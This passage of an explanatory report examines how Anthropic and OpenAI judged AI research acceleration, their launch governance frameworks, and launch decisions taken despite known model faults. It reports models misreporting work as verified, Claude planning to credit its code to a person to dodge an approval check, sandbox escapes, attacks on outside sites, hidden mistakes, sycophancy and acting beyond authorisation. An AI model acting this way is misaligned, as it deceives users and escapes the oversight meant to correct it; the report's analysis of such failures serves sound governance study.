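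People can also be badly wrong about their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Those tools are long out of date. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that developers who returned for a second trial were about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

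If Anthropic's staff overestimate in the same way, their true gain is smaller than 4× and the threshold is further off, which is reassuring. But the error would also show that people may know little about their own work with AI, and the rest of Anthropic's case relies on that knowledge.

Anthropic also uses an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. On this index, Claude models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the starting point. This looks like the acceleration the threshold is about. Anthropic attributes it to advances by human researchers, which it confirmed by interviewing the people involved. It considers this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details are sensitive, though it shared more of them with external reviewers. The interviews are also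 staff testimony, and people who make a discovery have some reason to believe they deserve the credit.

In the first weeks of internal use, employees also claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic concedes that checking only the positive claims introduces some bias. The February survey has the same problem, since Anthropic followed up with the people who thought most highly of the model.

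By November, the disputed figures were very close to the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. He cites a METR report published a few days earlier, which estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9×, and possibly by as much as 3×. METR's figure is for a different internal model, so it doesn't prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, but it makes it hard to defend a confident finding that Mythos 5.2 fell short. Mowshowitz says that these assessments are ultimately based on "vibes" once the data is in, although he thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good.

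### Failures with a count

The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 contains no staff survey. In its place, Anthropic puts more weight on the failures that Claude found in 886 everyday uses, and calls them a significant reason for concluding that the model can't replace researchers. The first is the release that Claude wrongly reported as healthy. The other four are:

| Example | What happened | Uses with a similar problem |
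|---|---|---|
| 2 | Claude changed a revenue report and declared it verified from end to end without running it. It failed as soon as the user ran it | 16 |
| 3 | Claude tried to record its own code as a person's work, because code written by an AI agent needed two approvals and not one. A permission check stopped it | 9 |
| 4 | Claude built a screenshot tool that could have taken over the user's browser during a video meeting. Its notes already contained a safer method | 4 |
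| 5 | Claude reported a security flaw on the strength of a test session in which it had done nothing | 3 |

The third example, unlike the rest, concerns Claude's conduct as much as its ability. Claude was following an instruction it had saved in its own memory files to always name the user as the author. It knew about the safeguard and had a standing plan for avoiding it. A more capable model with the same habit would be more dangerous, so it seems odd to count the example as evidence that the risk is low.

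If none of them overlap, these groups and the 41 unchecked guesses from the first example add up to 73 uses, or about 8%. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for people. It had Claude look for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. This assumes that competent employees hardly ever make such mistakes, but most engineers have probably had a colleague who said something was tested when it wasn't.

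The June card also includes four ordinary sessions, which is an improvement on the April card. An AI grader scored sessions for the value of the work, and Anthropic chose examples near the middle of the range. All four were largely successful. In one, Claude translated a set of safety test questions into six languages, fixed a login problem and updated the documentation. It also overwrote a change that another Claude session had made, and described its code as verified although it had edited the code since the last run. The user had to push it to run the final version.

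That session suggests why a very useful assistant can still be a poor replacement for an engineer. The translation job ended well because the engineer doubted the claim that it was finished, and nobody would have been there to doubt it if Claude had replaced the engineer.

To assess the pace of research, Anthropic uses internal measures that combine productivity estimates with usage and output data. It keeps most of them private for competitive reasons. It interprets them as showing that AI speeds up the company's work meaningfully but by much less than a factor of two, and helps more with engineering than with research judgment. The benchmark index rose from about 159 for Mythos Preview to 161 for Mythos 5. Anthropic takes this as a sign that April's jump did not start a continuing acceleration.

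### Models judged by comparison

Anthropic doesn't repeat the full assessment for every model. It judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of its most capable model, so the April finding on Mythos Preview also applied to Opus 4.8. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reasons that the model is less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and "not close to substituting" for research staff.

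This is reasonable, because tests that no longer rule anything out can still show which of two models is better. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, it was probably also wrong about some of the models it compared with them. In September, Anthropic again had to judge a new frontier model directly, and it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 "well below" its human researchers and engineers.

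### What outsiders found

METR assessed a version of Mythos 5 before its release, and Anthropic quotes the findings. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of which no public model had solved in METR's tests, and the model solved some of those. It still sometimes misread detailed instructions. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks".

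METR's view that the model was roughly on trend agrees with that of Anthropic's staff, but it is only partly independent because it drew some support from a small amount of extra evidence that Anthropic supplied. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from its own tests. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the company.

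METR's observations support Anthropic's general view that people who look closely at a model's work see weaknesses that don't show up in scores. The scores on the software tasks alone would have suggested only that the model was better than its predecessors. But METR's conclusion is about fully automating research, and a model that falls well short of that can still speed up research.

### Who gains from a reported weakness

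A company usually seems more believable when it admits its product's faults, because the admission goes against its interests. That reasoning applies fairly well to the reliability engineers' paragraph, which Anthropic placed in a chapter not meant to inform its safety findings, but not to a list of failures offered as proof that a model is below a risk threshold. Those failures help the company, since a model that crosses the threshold may need stronger safeguards or further analysis before the company can go ahead. In Anthropic's biology findings, for example, experts complained that Mythos Preview over-engineered its plans and couldn't tell feasible ones from infeasible ones, and Anthropic cites these faults as reasons why the model is below its threshold for novel weapons.

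Companies also describe the same models very differently to customers. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* takes its title from what an engineer at the software company Shopify said about using Fable 5.2 when the model launched. Staff engineers are well above entry level. Both accounts could be honest, because the engineer was choosing the tasks and directing the model, and people who provide launch quotes are rarely disappointed with the product. Still, a company that can draw on thousands of experiences will find some to support either account.

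Anthropic's main defense of using staff reports is that nothing better is available. Mythos Preview did so well on formal tests that the remaining doubts concern work that is hard to specify and score. The company also says that models tend to do worse in real use than on well-specified tests, an effect it knows best from software engineering. If so, relying on scores alone would exaggerate what a model can do. What METR observed in Mythos 5 is consistent with this.

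Anthropic doesn't claim the method is sound enough to rely on indefinitely. It calls reports from internal users subjective and possibly unreliable, and acknowledges that its assessments "increasingly rely on subjective judgments rather than easy-to-interpret empirical results". It was less confident that Mythos Preview was below the research threshold than it had been for any earlier model. It also disclosed finding oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities.

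Some of the bias would be easy to remove. Anthropic could follow up with staff who said no as well as those who said yes, and have someone outside the company choose which sessions to publish. It could also decide before each survey what answer would change its conclusion, as it did for Opus 4.

In February, Anthropic handled the uncertainty differently. It called its case that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model", so it prepared a report on the model's sabotage risk, of the kind its policy would have required if the model had crossed that threshold. The report made it less important whether the 16 employees were right.

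## Who decides on a launch and what can stop it

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a delegate decides, with advice from a committee. Both policies concern catastrophic harm. OpenAI sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a model whose only fault is handling outages badly would fall far below it.

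The table compares the two procedures. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who compiles the evidence | Subject experts on staff, who draft the risk assessment | Staff, who write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards |
| Who reviews it | Colleagues, and usually some outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company |
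| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Role of the board | Receives the decision; must approve it, with the Trust, only if the case depends heavily on comparisons with riskier competitors | Can review and reverse the decision |
| What blocks a launch by rule | Very little, and mainly after a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research | Dangerous capabilities without sufficient safeguards |
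| What staff can do | Report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish | Report suspected breaches; ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation |

### From fixed thresholds to an overall judgment

Anthropic's written rules used to be stricter. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required particular safeguards for models with particular abilities. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to protect the model against persistent misuse and against theft by non-state attackers.

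If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If it then lacked the required safeguards and had no adequate substitute, it had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, traces this approach to the policy's first version, in which Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

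Version 3, adopted in February 2026, replaced this with an overall assessment. Anthropic still states whether a model has crossed each threshold, but crossing one no longer triggers a fixed list of safeguards. The company describes the model's abilities and behavior, estimates the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe. Its new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

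A second argument for the change is that yes-or-no thresholds encourage a company to look for reasons to answer no. Anthropic's follow-up conversations in February, which reduced five yes answers to zero, may be an example. A company has less reason to do this if a yes has no automatic consequences.

But the old policy, version 2.2, also required stronger safeguards when there was enough doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under version 3.4, the AI research threshold counts as crossed only if Anthropic concludes that it has been. With Mythos Preview, the company's doubts led to an admission in the card. The old rule was probably weaker in practice than its wording suggests, though, since Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6 under it with a case that the company itself called tenuous.

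Some firm commitments remain. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse. It also promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
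- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own safety measures are worse than theirs.

These two promises leave a large gap. If three companies reach the threshold at about the same time and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't in the lead and its competitors aren't all safe. This seems more likely than either situation the policy covers. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its own judgment.

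The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The July version clarifies that steady or slowing progress doesn't cross the AI research threshold, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. The company can still weaken the policy, but publishing each change makes it hard to do so quietly.

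### Internal feedback

Before an assessment reaches the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision, Anthropic asks other staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. The experts may revise their draft in response. The report and the comments then go to the two decision-makers, and afterwards to the board and the Trust. Anthropic says it generally follows the same process for an update on a single model, such as the one in the Mythos Preview card.

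This step has become more important. Under version 2.2, Anthropic normally used comments to improve its methods for next time, and expected to ask for them before a decision only when the stakes were high. The board's position has weakened, however. It used to receive the report and the comments before the company went ahead, but Anthropic now promises only to send them promptly after the decision.

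A colleague could use this step to object to a biased survey, for example. Somebody may have done so, but Anthropic doesn't publish the comments. The policy also doesn't specify which experts to ask, how long they get, or whether they have to answer. A reliability engineer may not see the draft in time. Even if one did, a comment that the model misjudges outages would mostly strengthen the case for release, because it would be further evidence that the model can't replace technical staff.

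Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can use a separate channel to report it, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The board gets an update every quarter. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also mentions a new way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. These channels are for possible violations, so they don't help an engineer who thinks a launch follows the rules but is still a mistake.

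### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI still has the kind of rule that Anthropic gave up. It tracks its models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability in any of these areas needs security controls during development, and in biology or cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

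The process begins with automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, hasn't, or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed it, the group also reviews the safeguards and recommends releasing the model, testing further or adding protections. A high score can't block a launch by itself, because the group also considers how reliable the test was and any other evidence.

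Staff reports have a formal role in this process. To show that a model is safe to run with some independence, OpenAI may argue that it behaves well even in new situations. The framework suggests supporting this with evidence such as a lack of significant failures in reports from internal and external users. An engineer's report that a model had ignored an instruction and deleted data would weaken that argument, though a report that it had blamed the wrong server probably wouldn't.

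The group has little independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and appoints its chair, who settles disagreements. Leadership can also decide without the group, which, according to the framework, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board is a stronger check because it can reverse a decision. Its directors can ask for more information if they know what to ask for, but they learn about a model mainly from the people whose decision they might reverse, since OpenAI's leaders brief the board's safety committee on the evaluations for major releases.

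It has also become less clear who at OpenAI compiles the evidence. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says that the leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risk areas. This arrangement could help engineers' findings reach the assessment, because the assessors work closer to the people building the models. It may also make it harder for assessors to delay a product that their own team wants to ship.

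The Critical rule had its first test in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. By the time it formally rated the model Critical, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had already judged the new safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI can defend this under the wording of its rule, which requires a halt only until the company has specified safeguards. But OpenAI wrote those specifications itself, in the same weeks it was preparing the launch, so although the rule did slow the company down, the company decided by how much.

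OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a much lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, close to the one in California's law. It rules out deployment if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but OpenAI again judges what is acceptable.

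### Other companies

According to GovAI, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. The versions that the largest of them published in 2025 follow much the same pattern, and in each the company rates its own model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a review of the safety argument before the external launch of a model that reaches one of its capability levels. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it also requires a review before large-scale internal use. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 leaves the final decision to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. Under Meta's framework, from the same month, the company would not release a model that it rated "high" risk, and would stop developing one that it rated "critical", unless it could reduce the risk.

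### Three roles for a staff finding

A staff finding can block a launch, change the terms of release, or simply be recorded. Mythos Preview provides an example of each.

The model had to pass the 24-hour review before Anthropic's staff could use it widely. If the reviewers had found it willing to steal its own weights, research leadership would presumably have continued to block that use. This power to block the model applied to internal use, not to the public launch.

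Because the model was skilled at breaking into software, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. This was the strictest limit on the launch, and it came from the company's own judgment. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the RSP did not require it. Version 3.4 of the RSP still has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it would not require the limit today either.

The reliability engineers' paragraph went into the model card but had no apparent effect on who got the model or what they could do with it. Anthropic says the card's findings will inform future releases, so the paragraph may have had some influence later, but nobody outside the company can trace it.

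In the second role, some terms are much easier to ignore than others. A partner in a hurry could ignore Anthropic's warning about reckless actions, for instance. A restriction is harder to ignore if the developer builds it into the product. When a monitor pauses one of Astra's tasks in ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. Anthropic could have responded to its engineers' finding the same way, by making its tools ask for approval before any mitigation in a live system. This would have annoyed some customers, but it would have protected those who never read the model card.

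### Error budgets

Reliability engineers at Google have a rule under which their data do stop releases. The team responsible for a service first agrees on how much of the time it should work. The rest is its error budget. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% leaves

43,200 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

of failure. While some of this remains, the developers may release new versions, which are a common cause of outages. Once outages have used it up, releases stop until the service is back within its target, apart from urgent repairs and security fixes. Developers who want to ship and engineers who want stability don't have to argue about each release, because they agreed on the number beforehand.

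Such a budget could make the engineers' warning about Mythos Preview binding for a customer. In the earlier invented example, a wrong mitigation made an outage last an hour longer. One such mistake would use up more than a month's allowance and stop the customer's own releases.

None of the frameworks described above contains a running budget for a model's behavior, but xAI has set fixed limits, which are somewhat similar. Its August 2025 risk management framework made deployment conditional on a model lying in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and answering fewer than one in 20 prohibited requests. The company has at least committed itself in advance, but a model could lie in 49% of the MASK cases and still meet the honesty limit. The limits apply only to test results, so problems that staff notice in real use don't count.

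OpenAI has a stricter rule for training and testing. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams if a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This resembles a good on-call procedure, because the teams pause when in doubt and don't have to finish the investigation first. Launches have no equivalent rule, so if a staff member reports a serious problem the day before a release, there is no deadline after which the release stops by default.

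A developer could set a budget for everyday faults. Anthropic's June sample of 886 uses contained 41 unchecked guesses, while a hypothetical limit of 3% would have allowed 26. A model that met this limit would produce 41 or more by chance less than 1% of the time, so Anthropic would have had good grounds to hold the release and improve the model.

Rare and severe harms are different, first because they are so hard to measure. A service that handles a million requests a month and fails on 0.1% of them has about 1,000 failures, give or take 60 or so by chance. One month is enough to tell whether it is meeting its target. Now suppose that a model has a 1% chance each month of causing a catastrophe. The chance that it gets through a whole year without one is

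0.99^12 ≈ 0.89,

so a terribly dangerous model would probably have a perfect record when its successor came up for release.

The other difficulty is that a budget works only if the service can recover. Users who lose 40 minutes of service in March have a working service in April, and the team has learned something from the outage. The only sensible budget for catastrophes is zero, but a zero budget stops releases only after the first catastrophe.

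Budgets for warning signs might work better. Anthropic reports that versions of Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions in under 0.01% of completions, which could still be nearly 100 attempts per million. That is enough to measure, so a company could agree in advance to delay a release if the rate exceeded a limit. The company would still have to guess how often such attempts lead to something worse. Someone other than the product team would also need to count the attempts, since people under pressure to launch will be tempted to classify doubtful cases as harmless.

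### Outside evaluators

Outsiders get to see some of this process, but neither company's policy lets them stop a launch. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights prevent it from sharing, and they also assess whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, but the policy doesn't require it to wait for them before releasing a model.

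In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI leaves itself more discretion over outside checks. If it decides that a model needs deeper testing, it will work with independent evaluators "when available and feasible", and the Safety Advisory Group may ask outside experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI doesn't promise in the framework to let these evaluators and experts publish their findings. It publishes its own account of the results, which it may redact or summarize to protect intellectual property or safety.

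OpenAI announced in August that it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. Such tests check for dangerous abilities, so they are unlikely to reveal the everyday faults that staff notice over weeks of use.

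## Launch decisions made with known problems

OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched models with faults their staff had already noticed, and both have held a model back. Neither company publishes its internal discussions in full, but their statements, model cards and some leaks show roughly what staff knew before each decision and how much that knowledge affected it.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is franker and explains how the update passed review.

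OpenAI used four kinds of check. It ran automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as math and coding. Experienced staff talked with the model at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly covered what a malicious user could do. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

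The GPT-4o update did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but its launch process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the favorable results. It calls this decision "the wrong call" but doesn't say who made it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers' impressions.

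The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed because the test judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings used to train it. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. People often reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the ratings helped weaken the signal that had kept flattery in check. A model trained to win users' approval will probably do well on a test of that approval, even if it has other problems.

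The weight OpenAI should have given the testers' unease depends on how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates, which OpenAI doesn't report. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers complain about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would complain about 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 190 of the 950 good ones, so about 17% of their complaints would be right. Most complaints would be false alarms, but a 17% chance of a serious fault in a product with 500 million users would still justify another week of testing.

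After the launch, OpenAI acted much as a reliability engineer would, reducing the harm before working out the causes. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, and this removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then found several causes. Changes that had looked beneficial separately may have done the damage together, the launch process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI had overruled the people who sensed a problem.

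OpenAI didn't warn users in a system card, because it described its safety testing in system cards only for big launches. It hadn't announced this update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admits that it said too little in its release notes. It promised to explain known limitations even for small updates, to test for sycophancy before launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

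That last promise is the most relevant to engineers' findings, because it means testers' impressions can be enough to stop a launch. It is also hard to enforce, because OpenAI didn't say how many testers have to object, how strongly, or who decides whether they are right.

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

A year later, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market because of its hacking skills. In Anthropic's tests, the model found previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them, without human help. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes Logan Graham, head of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities (the frontier red team), as calling the model "extremely autonomous." Graham also compared its skills to those of an advanced security researcher.

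Anthropic says in the card that it decided against a general release largely because of these skills. Its partners, which maintain important software, could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require these restrictions, and the company judged under that policy that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic doesn't name the people who made the decision.

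The evidence was unusually easy to check. If a model breaks into a web browser, the browser's maker can repeat the attack and confirm the vulnerability. Nobody has to rely on a tester's subjective judgment or argue about whether a benchmark measures the right thing. The danger was also easy to explain to an executive, because a criminal could use the same attack.

Axios reported that Anthropic was refusing to release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, so the company presented this as a delay for models of this kind. The decision did not change what the RSP says about cyberattacks, but it was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making it generally available.

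### Fable 5, June 2026

About two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards. Fable 5 is a configuration of the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the company's benchmark index. The public therefore got a model with underlying abilities at least comparable to those of the model Anthropic had withheld in April. The company now relied on safeguards to control the risk instead of choosing who could use the model.

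Fable 5 also had a more ordinary fault. Anthropic disclosed in the card that the model did worse on suicide and self-harm than before. At least the staff who tested the model and wrote the card knew this before the launch, and Anthropic chose to release the model and work around the problem, largely through the system prompt.

Anthropic had also tested Mythos Preview on such conversations, but it put the results in an appendix and called them less relevant because few people would use the model. That reasoning did not apply to a model on general release, which some people will talk to when they are in danger.

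Changing the system prompt is a reasonable first response. OpenAI had shown with GPT-4o that a company can do it in one night, and it avoids the risk that retraining will cause a new fault. But it doesn't change the underlying model. A business that builds its own app on the model normally writes its own system prompt, so it may get the regression without the correction unless its developers read the warning in the model card and write similar instructions themselves. The model could therefore do well in a test of Anthropic's own app and still do badly in other apps.

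The RSP covers catastrophes rather than harms to individuals, so it gave Anthropic no threshold for judging the regression in the model's responses to people in crisis. The July version did not add one. After GPT-4o, OpenAI at least promised to treat faults in a model's ordinary behavior as a formal reason to delay a launch.

### Warnings about testing at OpenAI, 2026

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The Times saw the messages. It also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

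Months later, models being tested broke out of their isolated environments and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face and other organizations. The Times counts about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems did things nobody had told them to do. Some hacked or tried to break into outside organizations, and others hid mistakes, made up data or moved files onto the open internet.

OpenAI was also slow to report one such problem. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the company's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorization. The breach that Australia's prime minister made public happened in June, but OpenAI didn't tell the country until September, in an email to a public mailbox. The company later apologized.

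OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. Pusateri acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some development. In the quoted reply, Pusateri didn't address the two emails or the executives' answer to them.

It is hard to know whether better monitoring would have prevented the incidents, but some evidence from OpenAI suggests that it might have. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, the company already had adequate protection and was not applying it to its own tests. In a statement on the incident, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and much more computing power for monitoring its models'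 reasoning. The two employees had been asking for better monitoring months earlier.

Staff also have to act on what monitoring finds. On September 20, a research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches was already in force and covered this case, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use for its most powerful models, and resumed training only after cutting off their internet access.

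Between the summer's incidents and this one, OpenAI also launched a model that it knew was harder to monitor. One way to catch misbehavior is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, this reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehavior than before. The company's researchers and outside experts had warned about this decline. OpenAI disclosed the problem and released the model on September 3.

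Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. In September, OpenAI said it was also preparing a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, including behavior seen in training and testing. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. Outsiders therefore depend largely on OpenAI to disclose them voluntarily.

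### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Times attributed the decision to security concerns, and The Business Times' headline, *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, suggests another reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave a narrower explanation, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about the work it had done. Jain did not cite the model's hacking skills. The model that reached the chatbot on September 20 was a different one.

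According to Mint's summary of the Wall Street Journal report that broke the story, the safety team had seen the model sometimes continue a task without asking for permission, use outside tools when that was unsafe, and fail to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done. The Journal also reported more deception than in the previous version.

The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness". In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain describes a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. Suppose an engineer asks a model to restart a failing service, but the model lacks permission. A lazy model gives up, while an overeager one finds someone else's password and restarts the service anyway. If developers reward a model only for finishing the job, the overeager response scores higher than both the lazy response and the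 right one, which is to stop and ask.

The problem is worse if the model also misreports its work. A user who believes the false report doesn't know that the model went too far, and so has no reason to undo the damage or take away its access.

These faults resemble those Anthropic's staff found in Mythos Preview, which kept going when it should have waited for a person and, in early versions, reported steps it hadn't carried out. Anthropic described the faults in its model card, warned its partners and let them use the model. OpenAI withheld a model over similar faults, but it had planned to release that model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, where far more people would have used it.

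OpenAI had promised after GPT-4o that deception and poor reliability could block a launch, and in this case they apparently did. But Jain's statement includes no failure rate and no definition of "the bar", so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model fell. Because the model was never released, California's law also didn't require OpenAI to publish a transparency report on it.

Circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to decide against releasing the model. It had just suspended training, was about to apologize to Australia, and faced a motion from Florida's attorney general that would stop it from developing new models without additional safeguards. Customers also already had a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, which had been out for less than four weeks. OpenAI might have released the unreleased model in a calmer month.

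OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects.

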